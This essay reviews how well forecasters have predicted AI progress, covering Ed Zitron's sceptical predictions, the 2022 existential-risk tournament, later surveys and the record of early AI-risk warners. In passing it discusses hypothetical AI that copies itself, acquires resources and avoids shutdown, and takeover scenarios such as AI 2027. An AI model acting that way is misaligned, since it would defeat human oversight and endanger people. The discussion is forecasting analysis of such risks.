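Luu remarks that one could still say Meta is dying and "just hasn't died yet". Zitron gave no date for its death, so nobody can prove him wrong about that. But a company that is already dying should show symptoms, such as falling sales. The closest thing to a symptom in these figures is that Meta's profit grew by only 10 percent in the first half of 2026. Zitron's evidence was an outside estimate that Facebook was losing users, while most other estimates showed it gaining them. He also argued that a Google executive had ruined its search engine by putting advertising revenue first. Even if true, that would be a reason to expect Google's revenue to rise, at least for a while.

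Other predictions by Zitron were simply wrong. Google had forecast that Gemini, its AI assistant, would have 500 million users by the end of 2025. Zitron called the number so unrealistic that Google should have fired its chief executive, but Gemini reached 750 million. He also thought that Cursor, a company that makes AI tools for programmers, had no realistic buyer, but it sold for $60 billion. His most important claims were about the technology. A forum user, simianwords, has collected his statements from 2024, including one that he saw "no signs" that the design behind current language models could do significantly more. The models then improved enormously, but in January 2026 he was still saying they were basically the same as a year earlier.

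Luu thinks Zitron's tone makes this worse, because a forecaster who says that only a fool could disagree is claiming near certainty and should almost never be wrong. Luu compares Zitron, who kept predicting that progress would stop, with Kurzweil, who kept predicting explosive progress, because neither lost confidence when his predictions failed.

Luu worked alone, expected his review to contain errors, and corrected at least one after publishing it. But he was careful in places where Zitron's other critics were not. One of them marked Zitron wrong because OpenAI did not collapse within two years. Luu checked the post and found that Zitron had said the company would either collapse or raise a lot more money. OpenAI did raise the money, but Luu left the prediction out of the score because a company that spends more than it earns must do one or the other.

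### "He's just early"

Luu read hundreds of comments by Zitron's defenders. Some said that a critic had answered one claim but not another, or that Zitron had never said the things he was quoted as saying. Others pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been wrong too, which is true but doesn't make Zitron right. A few said Luu worked for the chipmaker Nvidia, which he doesn't. A common reply was that Zitron was early rather than wrong. This makes no sense for his claim that the models weren't improving, because future events can't undo improvements that have already happened.

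Zitron has said little in reply to the criticism of his forecasts. *How Accurate Have Ed Zitron's Predictions Been?* reports that when *Vanity Fair* asked him about his wrong predictions, he answered that he had learned a lot since 2024, and adds that the errors Luu found run up to November 2025. Zitron defends his motives in *The Hater's Guide To The AI Bubble*, saying he owns no shares and has no bets against any company. He also says he was right about the fad for NFTs, a kind of digital collectible, and suspected trouble at the cryptocurrency exchange FTX months before it collapsed. These would count in his favour, but he chose the examples himself, as Kurzweil's admirers choose theirs.

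Zitron's story fits the persecuted-visionary narrative. He has written that some men dislike him because they find emotional honesty difficult, and that his thorough work "reflects badly" on people who are less thorough. If critics attack him because he is right, their attacks count as evidence for his views. In the *Guardian* interview *Ed Zitron on big tech, backlash, boom and bust*, Rose (2026) imagines a future film about the bursting of the AI bubble, with Zitron as the eccentric loner whose warnings nobody heeded. The bubble had not burst when Rose wrote this.

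People had listened to Zitron, though, as they had to Ehrlich. *AI's Biggest Skeptic Sees a Bubble* (Bateman and Zitron, 2025) is a podcast from the Carnegie Endowment, a well-known American think tank. Its introduction calls his analyses of AI companies' finances "must-reads, even for his critics" and says he was among the first to call AI a bubble. The Argument's *AI's biggest critic has lost the plot* argues, by contrast, that costs have fallen and businesses have adopted AI, and that his writing has become less concrete as his economic case has become harder to make.

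Luu notes that Zitron also made fewer dated predictions after saying that it "isn't super useful to attach things to time". In *AI Bubble 2027*, Zitron sets out the conditions that he thinks will burst the bubble, and mocks the scenario *AI 2027* for not committing to a prediction. Conditions can be a good substitute for a date, since other people can check whether they are approaching. For that to work, he would also have to say what would convince him that there was no bubble.

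Zitron's claim about money is still unresolved. AI companies have spent heavily, and share prices may yet fall because the companies can't earn the money back. If that happens, he will have been early about the finances, but he will still have been wrong to claim in 2024 that the models had nearly reached their limit.

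## Superforecasters and AI experts: the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Luu had to decide years afterwards what Kurzweil and Zitron had meant, so their admirers could dispute his scores. Forecasting tournaments avoid most of these disputes by fixing the wording, dates and scoring before anyone answers. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which Philip Tetlock helps to run, held a tournament on threats to human survival. AI experts argued for months with superforecasters, who tended to be less worried about AI. Each side also made predictions that the institute could check within a few years.

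### How the tournament worked

Before the tournament, people often took their figures for the risk of human extinction from the philosopher Toby Ord's own estimates in *The Precipice*. The economist Ezra Karger, who ran the tournament with Tetlock, explains in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) that they wanted many people to answer the same precisely worded questions. They spent about six months on definitions. They defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10 percent of humanity within five years, and extinction as fewer than 5,000 people being left.

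The 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, most of whom specialised in AI, biological threats, nuclear weapons or climate. The recruiting notice, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, asked for at least three hours a week and offered between $2,000 and $10,000, depending on how active and accurate a person was. The organisers also paid participants for explanations that persuaded others.

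The tournament ran from June to October and had four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in separate teams of superforecasters and experts. In the third stage the organisers merged these teams, and in the fourth each team saw the other teams' forecasts. Participants could revise their answers at every stage. There were 59 numbered questions, which the institute later counted as 172, presumably because many covered several dates. Some were about 2024 and others about 2100.

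A correct forecast of extinction can't be rewarded afterwards, so the organisers used a method called reciprocal scoring for dates after 2030. Suppose a superforecaster puts the risk at 0.1 percent, but expects the typical superforecaster to say 0.4 percent and the typical expert 3 percent. She gives all three numbers, and her score depends on how close the last two are to the groups' actual answers. People who do well at this also tend to do well on short-range questions, but the method may partly reward familiarity with one's own group. According to Hadshar's summary of the AI forecasts, written with the institute, superforecasters scored higher than experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters.

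### A gap of almost eight times

| Median forecast | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| AI causes extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |
| AI causes a catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| Advanced AI exists | 2060 | 2046 |
| World economy grows more than 15% in a year before 2100 | 2–3% | 25% |

The two groups gave almost the same chance, about 0.004 percent, that asteroids and other natural causes would end humanity by 2100, so the experts weren't simply more pessimistic about everything. Forecasters can estimate that risk from a long natural record, but they have no such record for advanced AI.

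The superforecasters also took the risk from AI seriously, and thought AI was more likely than nuclear war to cause extinction. When the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among the dangers, both groups gave AI the largest share.

The experts' figure comes from only 29 people, who don't represent AI researchers in general. About 42 percent of all the experts had attended an effective altruist meetup, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters, according to the full report as quoted in a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. Effective altruists try to do as much good as possible, and many of them worry about AI.

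Estimates this small also depend on how the question is asked. In a separate survey of the public, people who answered in odds, such as "1 in 1,000", gave extinction risks about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. An institute employee thought this affected the tournament's participants less, since the experts already had opinions and the superforecasters were used to probabilities. That is likely, but the answer format could still have changed their estimates by a lot.

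### Why so few people changed their minds

The organisers had hoped that experts would supply knowledge, superforecasters would supply judgement, and the two groups would converge. The institute reports that few participants changed their minds, even among the most active. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues suggest in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (2025) that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views because they had little fear that forecasts for distant dates would embarrass them. The strongest believers in AI risk made extreme predictions for the long term but not for the short term, and they overestimated how worried other people were.

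Some participants give more ordinary reasons. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, says in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* that he noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning, and that participants had to spread their arguments over too many questions. His main success was with someone who doubted that an AI could ever understand cause and effect, and who became less sure after McCluskey recommended some reading. Many others thought recent AI progress was hype, like earlier waves of excitement. Another participant recalled that replies often took more than a week, and by then he had forgotten the details. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19 percent of the superforecasters.

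Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, had put the chance of extinction from AI at 33 percent. The results made him consider deferring to experts or the majority over his own reading of the arguments. He lowered his estimate to between 20 and 25 percent, still far above either group's. He would have gone lower, but the sceptics' arguments that McCluskey described didn't impress him. He joked that by refusing to give way he was following the example of the experts and superforecasters.

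### Eleven sceptics and eleven worriers

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with fewer people and a single subject, AI risk. It ran an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and eleven "concerned" experts. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, and other effective altruists had suggested the concerned group. Over eight weeks the typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical concerned expert spent 31.

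| Median answer | Sceptics | Worriers |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI better than humans at over 95% of economically relevant kinds of thinking by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| AI causes extinction, a huge fall in population or very low wellbeing within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

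Many participants said the arguments they heard did not cause the small changes in their estimates. Each side could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues later published the study in *Risk Analysis* as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025).

The participants also looked for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers by 2030 would change their minds most. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar body would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics thought there was only about a 1 percent chance of this, and if it happened, they would raise their estimate of catastrophe from 0.1 percent to 1 percent. If it didn't, which they thought about 99 percent likely, their estimate should fall only slightly,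 to about 0.09 percent, because the two possible estimates, weighted by their probabilities, have to average out to the current one.

Resolving one of the top cruxes would narrow the 22.7-percentage-point gap by an average of 1.2 points. Economic effects in the next few years and progress in many AI abilities are often debated, but they were not strong cruxes. Neither side had a quick way to correct its view, though the worriers said they would be reassured if METR found no such abilities by 2030.

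The two groups agreed much more about the next thousand years than about this century. If one of the terrible outcomes happens around 2450, for the reasons the more worried group gave, that group will have been early in the strict sense, but by about four centuries. Precautions designed for the AI of the 2020s would probably be useless by then.

Much of the remaining disagreement was about the starting point. Sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. Worriers started from the example of humans, a more intelligent species that spread across the planet and wiped out large mammals on most continents. Worriers also put more trust in arguments with many steps, which sceptics doubted were any use for forecasting. If an argument depends on six independent claims, each 80 percent likely, the chance that all six are true is only 26 percent.

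The same arithmetic can also support the worriers. One reader of the summary argued that survival requires many things to go right. If people need six safeguards and each has an independent 80 percent chance of working, the chance that all six work is also 26 percent. Which side the arithmetic favors therefore depends on whether one expects AI to be safe unless several things go wrong, or dangerous unless several things go right. A forecaster's record on short-range questions doesn't show which expectation is correct.

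### Grading the first 38 questions

By September 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute could grade 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. The table uses the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* and shows the probability each group had given to the results AI later achieved.

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
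|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in dozens of subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts' forecasts were closer every time, but they also gave each result less than a 50% chance. The result at the Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians, surprised both groups most.

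Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, the experts by more. In 2024 hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while superforecasters had predicted $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with predictions of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, and were closer to the truth on AI but further from it on climate. Some of the AI experts' success may therefore come from a general tendency to be optimistic about technology in one's own field, although mostly different people made the AI and climate forecasts.

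Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering within their own fields were almost equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. As in Tetlock's earlier study, though, individual forecasters couldn't beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other continuing the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions asked about rare events, which didn't happen, or about things that change slowly. The median of everyone's answers was much more accurate than the typical individual, but there was no evidence that even the median beat the trend rule.

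The institute also compared each person's accuracy on these questions with their estimates of long-range risk. The correlations were all close to zero, so the better short-range forecasters tended to be neither more worried nor more sceptical about long-range risk than the others.

### What the Olympiad gold can and can't prove

Forecasters who give many unrelated events a 2.3 percent chance should see about one in 43 of them happen. One surprise like the Olympiad gold is therefore weak evidence that the superforecasters were badly calibrated, and comparing the two groups is more informative. The experts gave the result an 8.6 percent chance, 3.7 times the superforecasters' 2.3 percent. Someone who began with even odds on which group understood AI progress better should now be about 79 percent confident that it was the experts.

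Multiplying the same kind of ratio for all four results gives odds of about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour. This overstates the evidence because the results were not independent: they all depended on AI models improving faster than most people expected. If that one surprise explains all four, the fair odds are probably closer to 3 or 4 to 1. This is still evidence that the minority who expected fast progress understood something the superforecasters missed.

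It doesn't follow that the experts were also right about extinction. In a survey after the tournament, the organisers asked participants to suppose that artificial general intelligence (AGI), here meaning cheap AI that could fully replace human labour or transform the world as much, would arrive by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' estimate of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225 percent to 1 percent, and the experts' rose from 2 percent to 6 percent. The experts' estimate went from about nine times the superforecasters' to six times. Superforecasters who had been right about the speed of AI would have been more worried, but they would still have put the risk far lower than the experts did.

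Waiting until 2100 won't settle the matter either, because both estimates make survival very likely. Someone who thought in 2022 that the 3 percent and 0.38 percent estimates were equally likely to be right should still be about 49 percent confident in the 3 percent estimate if humanity survives to 2100. The next forecasts of AI progress will be scored in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who has written a great deal about the dangers of AI, will have said by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1 percent chance and experts 9 percent.

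### The 2025 AI forecasting survey

The 2025 AI forecasting survey, which the website AI Digest ran around the start of that year, tested the forecasts of people who expected rapid progress. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, describes the survey's 421 participants as mostly people early in their careers. Half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Three quarters thought there was more than a 10 percent chance that such machines would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction.

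| Question, for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research tasks (human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing faults in real software | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, computer-security contests | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, everyday tasks on a computer | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics problems | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly rate of revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16bn | $30.4bn |
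| Americans naming technology as the country's most important problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

They did well on most of the technical questions. Their worst technical miss was Cybench, partly because some of them thought companies would be reluctant to publish high computer security scores. They were much less accurate about money and public opinion. Even these enthusiasts expected only about half of the revenue the three companies were earning by the end of the year. One reason was that the survey gave them an out-of-date starting figure of $4.7 billion. The true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion, but even tripling that, the fastest growth many of them assumed, gives only $19.2 billion.

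They also greatly overestimated how worried Americans would become about technology. Muehlhauser noticed the same pattern in older futurists, who judged technology better than its effects on society. As in the tournament, people's accuracy was unrelated to their broader beliefs. Those who expected human-level machines by 2030 scored about the same as those who expected them later.

### The superforecasters move

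Since 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has also run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a regular survey of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), participants forecast when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. The panel's definition of AGI was an AI system that can outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert and the median superforecaster each gave such agreement an 80 percent chance of happening before 2100. If it does happen, the experts' median year is 2050 and the superforecasters' is 2047.

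The often-quoted expert date of 2050 for AGI leaves out the 20 percent chance that it won't arrive this century. With that included, the chance of AGI by 2050 is 80 percent of 50 percent, or about 40 percent. The experts gave a 75 percent chance of AGI by 2065 if it comes at all, so the overall chance reaches 50 percent in the late 2050s.

In 2022 superforecasters expected advanced AI 14 years later than experts did, but by 2026 they expected AGI three years earlier than experts did. The two surveys defined the technology differently and asked different people, so the dates don't show how much anyone's forecast changed. A better comparison comes from the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered the panel's question about AI's impact by 2040 in both 2025 and 2026. They rated the impact on a ten-point scale on which credit cards are a 7 and electricity is an 8. In nine months the experts'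 average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

These changes are modest, and about three quarters of the participants stayed within one point of their first answer. But the superforecasters moved about twice as far as the experts, which roughly halved the gap between them. Four months of argument in 2022 had barely narrowed the gap between the two groups on extinction. The panel didn't establish why people changed their answers about impact, but nobody was trying to persuade them, so new evidence about AI is the most likely reason.

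Even the updated forecasts soon looked cautious. The panel estimated the longest software task AI would be able to complete with 80 percent reliability by the end of 2026, measured by the time a human expert would need. The experts' median was 3.4 hours and the superforecasters' was 3.5. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR reported that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. Superforecasters expected AI to manage eight-hour tasks by 2028, and experts expected it by 2030.

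## The record of those who warned early about AI

Many of the experts who out-forecast the superforecasters on AI belonged to the AI-risk community, a loose network of researchers, forecasters and writers who had been warning for years that advanced AI could be catastrophic. Its best-known founder is Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American writer who in 2000 helped start what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). For most of the community's history, few outsiders took it seriously. By late 2026, several former critics were saying that it had been right.

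The people who warned early about AI made several claims, and as with Wegener's theory, some could be true and others false. They said that AI would matter enormously, that it would come soon, that engineers would build it in a particular way, that it would be dangerous, and that certain measures would reduce the danger.

### Whether AI would matter

In the summer of 2015 the journalist Dylan Matthews went to a conference of effective altruists, expecting to hear about mosquito nets and farm animals. Most people there wanted to talk about AI, and Nick Bostrom, Elon Musk and others discussed an AI takeover on the main panel. Matthews then wrote an article for the American news site Vox, worrying that a movement able to help the world's poorest people was becoming absorbed in speculation about a technology that didn't exist. Eleven years later, in *The AI people have been right a lot*, he calls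 it "extremely, extremely obvious that I was wrong".

He is careful about what he takes back. The people he met in 2015 disagreed about how dangerous AI was, and they still do. But they shared a belief that AI might be hugely important, would probably improve quickly and was worth a career. Chris Olah, then at Google, went on to co-found the AI company Anthropic, and Amanda Askell, then a philosophy student, now shapes the character of its model, Claude. Buck Shlegeris, then a programmer at PayPal, founded the safety research group Redwood Research.

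Matthews blames two habits of thought for his doubts about AI. He assumed that if AI were such a big deal, computer scientists would be issuing joint warnings, as climate scientists do, and banks and insurers would be preparing for the shock. He also distrusted anything that sounded like futurism. He could think about self-driving cars, because companies were already testing them, but an AI that could outsmart a person took too many leaps of imagination.

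The first habit is an argument from silence, which works only if the silent institutions would have spoken up about a true claim. Suppose they say nothing about 90 percent of the technologies that will transform the world, because nobody pays them to look so far ahead, and nothing about 99 percent of those that won't. Someone who gives AI a 10 percent chance of being transformative should then lower it only to about 9 percent because of their silence. Most computer scientists did not foresee how far deep learning, the method behind today's AI, would go, so Matthews could infer very little from their silence.

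The second habit was more reasonable, given how badly most futurists have done. Matthews mentions the Extropians, a group of technological optimists whose speculations went badly wrong. He says that reasoning from first principles "turned out to work shockingly well in this case", but it is one case, and he remembers it through the people whose careers flourished. He also has some reason to think well of the community, since he now works for the renamed Open Philanthropy, which has funded much work on AI risk. Still, his new policy is modest. He used to dismiss outright any prediction that the economy would grow by 30 percent a year, and now he listens but remains extremely sceptical.

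The computer scientist Scott Aaronson also admits that he missed the AI boom, but he doubts there is a lesson in it. In *On being wrong about AI*, he writes that the few who foresaw it, notably Kurzweil, gave dates so absurdly precise that they seemed to have no sound method. Even with hindsight, he knows of no principle that would have led him to the right answer. He changed his mind during the pandemic, when he saw evidence that the AI methods worked, and then spent two years working on safety at OpenAI.

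The people who warned early about AI were right that it would matter, whatever their methods. By autumn 2026, OpenAI had published more than 700 papers solving hundreds of open mathematical problems, and an Anthropic mathematician working with Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous of them.

### How soon it would come

Members of the community have misjudged the timing of AGI in both directions. Yudkowsky was far too early, since he once thought his own small team had a substantial chance of building it before 2010. The best-known estimate from the next generation put AGI too late.

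In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, drafted a report called "Bio Anchors". She used biological quantities, such as the computation a human brain performs between birth and adulthood, to estimate roughly how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI. She then projected how fast chips would get cheaper, algorithms more efficient and budgets larger, to estimate when someone could afford to train one. Her median estimate was about 2050, with a 10 percent chance by 2036.

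An estimate like this is very sensitive to the projected rates. The basic calculation is:

years to wait = doublings needed × years per doubling

Suppose training needs a million times more effective computation than today's largest projects use, or about 20 doublings. If cheaper chips, better algorithms and bigger budgets together double the available amount every 18 months, the wait is 30 years. If algorithms improve faster than expected and each doubling takes a year, the wait is 20 years.

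Critics think Bio Anchors made roughly this mistake about algorithms. Its defenders say it mainly left out how much AI would speed up AI research before the end point. By 2022 Cotra had moved her median to about 2040. Nobody can grade the original date of 2050 yet, and the experts surveyed in 2026 gave the same median year, assuming AGI comes this century. But the people who know the report best agree that its date was too late.

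Yudkowsky thinks this error did damage. In a post from late 2025, *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, he argued that Open Philanthropy and its allies had spread bad estimates and based their funding on them. His examples were Cotra's estimate of 30 years and a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith that put the risk of an AI catastrophe at about 5 percent. He compared the foundation to a man in an expensive suit on a sinking steamship, telling passengers it has a 10 percent chance of going down within the week. He asked insiders for evidence that anyone with shorter timelines and a higher estimate of the risk had controlled substantial funding before ChatGPT came out in November 2022.

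A researcher who had worked with the foundation's money agreed that in 2020 it broadly believed in a median timeline of 30 years and about a 10 percent chance of ruin. He thought this made little difference to grants for technical research, because people plan for the futures they can still influence, and those are mostly the ones where AI comes soon. Another person, who had helped to build a follow-up model with shorter timelines, said its basic argument already existed in a spreadsheet in December 2021, although the model's release two months after ChatGPT looks like a response to fashion.

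A third answer partly supports Yudkowsky's complaint. Its writer remembered a private talk in 2018 at which people close to Open Philanthropy took short timelines seriously but demanded secrecy, because they feared outsiders would hear that AI was important and miss that it was dangerous. If this memory is accurate, some of the foundation's circle were less wrong than their public documents, but nobody can check the forecasts they kept private.

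Yudkowsky deserves credit for naming the evidence that would change his mind, but he also said that internal debate, and public statements giving a 10 percent chance of AGI by 2036, would not count. The researcher who had agreed about the 30 years thought that Open Philanthropy looked "great in retrospect", because it spent money on the chance of AGI within two decades when almost everyone else thought AGI was far off. The foundation was earlier than the general public but later than Yudkowsky.

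The community's recent short-range forecasts have been good. Matthews praises the predictions for 2025 that Cotra and another forecaster, Peter Wildeford, made at the end of 2024. Their main error was expecting too little revenue. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, surprised people in 2024 by projecting $520 billion of AI infrastructure spending for 2026. When Matthews wrote, spending for that year was on track to reach $650–700 billion.

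### How engineers would build it

Yudkowsky's ideas about how AI would develop are easiest to judge against a rival's. In 2008 he debated the subject with the economist Robin Hanson, in an exchange later collected in a book. Yudkowsky thought that a small group might build a system able to improve itself fast enough to overtake the rest of the world, a process they called "foom". Hanson expected slower progress spread over many organisations. He also expected copies of human brains running on computers to come before AI designed from scratch.

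In 2022 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano scored the debate in the comments on the post *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records*. The table combines his scores with those of other readers.

| Issue | Yudkowsky | Hanson | Who looks closer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where AI's knowledge comes from | General methods | Hand-built databases of facts would be usable well before ordinary writing | Yudkowsky, since language models learn from ordinary writing |
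| How long it takes | Sooner than most people thought | Perhaps centuries | Yudkowsky |
| Who builds it | A small team | Many large projects | Hanson |

Hanson had based his long timeline on researchers' estimates of how much of the distance to human ability their field had covered. Melanie Mitchell, who studies how machines make analogies, said her field had covered 5 percent in 20 years, which at a steady pace means 400 years in all. Christiano gave a 2022 language model ten of the letter puzzles used in her field, and it solved nine.

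Yudkowsky did worse at predicting who would build AI. Christiano pointed out that AI projects already cost billions of dollars, and that nine people taking over the world looked even less likely than it had in 2008. Oliver Habryka, who runs the site where they were arguing, replied that OpenAI had only about 30 people when it released GPT-2. Ten months later, another reader counted nearly 300 contributors to GPT-4. Habryka accepted that this was evidence against him and said he had become less confident in small teams.

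The idea of a sudden takeoff is still partly plausible. METR found in November 2026 that Anthropic's models had been improving at nearly twice their earlier rate since October 2025, and that AI itself was probably responsible for most of the increase. AI is therefore helping to improve AI, as Yudkowsky expected, but inside a large company and over months. Researchers still dispute whether the process will run away. On Patel's podcast episode *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, gives more than a 50 percent chance to an intelligence explosion that yields AIs better than any human expert before 2029, while Ege Erdil, the other guest, gives about 20 percent.

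### How far to trust the person who was first

In April 2022 Yudkowsky published a post arguing that humanity was almost certain to die soon. Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, thought the post contained few new arguments and moved people mainly because Yudkowsky had written it. In *On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates*, Garfinkel (2022) listed some of Yudkowsky's past errors to warn against deferring to him too much.

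The worst of these forecasts dates from 1999, when Yudkowsky, then about 20, predicted that nanotechnology, or molecule-sized machines, would cause a catastrophe between 2003 and 2015. According to *Is rushing friendly AI our best hope of preventing grey goo*, he put the chance that it would wipe out humanity at 70 percent or more. The forecast was wrong rather than early, because no such machines were close to existing by 2015. Nobody averted the catastrophe either, since the AI that Yudkowsky wanted to build as a defence didn't exist. Garfinkel's list also included Yudkowsky's hope of building AGI before 2010 and his high confidence in a sudden takeoff.

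Some readers compared this to digging up somebody's bad school essay. Garfinkel replied that very few people of that age decide that a new technology will probably kill everyone within about a decade and start an organisation to prevent it. The old forecast also closely resembled the one Yudkowsky was making in 2022.

The complaint about selection was stronger, and Garfinkel largely conceded it. From the start, he had called his examples cherry-picked. In later reflections he explained that he had written down the ones that came to mind, and that with more thought he might have added some that favoured Yudkowsky. He would have dropped one example or hedged it more. He had also concluded that Yudkowsky's estimates deserve no more weight than those of other established researchers, and he thought he should have defended this main conclusion better or left it out. Garfinkel's list is evidence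 that Yudkowsky has been confidently wrong about large matters, but it can't show how often, because nobody has counted Yudkowsky's predictions.

Yudkowsky's defenders also thought Garfinkel was measuring the wrong thing. Cautious people avoid mistakes by claiming very little, and anyone who opens up a new subject will get some of it wrong. On this view, a sensible reader should take Yudkowsky's ideas seriously but discount his confidence.

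That works for researchers looking for ideas, but a person with money to allocate also needs the probabilities. Suppose a foundation is considering work to prevent engineered pandemics. If AI has a 95 percent chance of killing everyone first, that work matters in only 5 percent of futures. If the chance is 10 percent, it matters in 90 percent of them, which makes it 18 times as valuable. Garfinkel adds that people can be early because they are overconfident and believe more than the evidence supports. Someone who was doubtful at first and later persuaded has at least shown that he responds to evidence.

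Yudkowsky has hardly any forecasting scores, so they cannot settle the matter. In May 2022 DeepMind announced Gato, a single model that could chat, play video games and control a robot arm. Users of the forecasting site Metaculus then moved their predicted dates for AGI much earlier, in one case from 2034 to 2026. Yudkowsky mocked them for not changing their forecasts until Gato, since it only combined methods that researchers had already published. Jotto999 (2022) objected in *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* that Yudkowsky was implying he had a fine record while making no forecasts on Metaculus.

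Kokotajlo, who shared many of Yudkowsky's views, thought the mockery of Metaculus was fair but agreed that Yudkowsky "barely has any track record to speak of". Jotto999 changed "claimed" to "implied" after Kokotajlo pointed out that Yudkowsky had never made the claim outright. Another reader, Zack Davis, noted that judging afterwards whose view made events less surprising is too subjective to count as a track record. This also applies to the scoring of the Hanson debate, where neither Yudkowsky nor Hanson had written his predictions in a form that others could score.

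### From capabilities to danger

The Dutch historian Rutger Bregman used to think that young researchers who devoted their careers to rogue AI were wasting their talent. In *Yes, you should panic about AI*, Bregman (2026) asks readers to imagine one group of experts that makes reasonable statements but has been wrong for a decade, and another that makes insane statements but has been right. He puts Ed Zitron in the first group and Kokotajlo in the second, and thinks people should listen to the second.

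Bregman concedes to the sceptics that the forecasts that have come true are about what AI can do. He says the successful forecasters looked at a graph of chips, algorithms and abilities and assumed the line would keep rising. The claim that AI will kill people rests instead on reasoning about what goals a very capable system would have and whether anyone could correct it. Success at extending trends is only weak evidence of skill at that kind of reasoning. In the 2022 tournament, participants' accuracy on short-range questions had almost no relation to their views about extinction.

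His two groups also leave out many people, including some described by the philosopher Dan Williams. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026), Williams agrees that the record on capabilities seems to favour the warners over many of their critics. He defends a "responsible" scepticism that accepts the rapid progress but doubts that AI will quickly become superintelligent or transform the world within a few years. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take a similar position in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world enormously without becoming anything like a separate species. The warners' success against Zitron is little evidence that they will turn out to be right against critics like these.

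Williams argues against the warners but knows of no decisive reason to reject their view, and he thinks governments should give this heavy weight. In his view, even the best objections would show only that the warners are wrong about speed and scale.

The case for danger was also slow to take a form that others could examine. In 2010 Ben Goertzel, an AGI researcher, complained that he had skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject without finding a clear logical argument. He had to put together his own version, in which an advanced AGI built without a provably friendly design will probably improve itself very suddenly, and will then probably destroy humanity. He didn't believe this argument. Bostrom and others later laid out the case at book length, and Yudkowsky's defenders say that the basic argument never needed a sudden takeoff. In either form, showing that such a disaster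 is possible falls far short of showing that it is likely.

### The charge of crying wolf

Critics often say that people who warned early about AI have predicted doom from one model after another, and that nothing has happened. In *The AI vibe shift*, Krishnan recalls a time when people feared that even a small improvement might set off a runaway intelligence explosion. The criticism is easier to judge when it specifies who made each prediction and when.

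| Who warned | When | Warning | Due by | Result by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | 1999 | Nanotechnology probably destroys humanity | 2015 | Wrong |
| OpenAI | 2019 | People could use the full GPT-2 model to produce fake news and abuse on a large scale | No date | The company released it nine months later, having seen no strong evidence of misuse |
| *AI 2027* | 2025 | A scenario in which AI kills most people with biological weapons | 2030 | Not due |
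| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | 2026 | More than a 10 percent chance that AI wipes out humanity | About 2036 | Not due |

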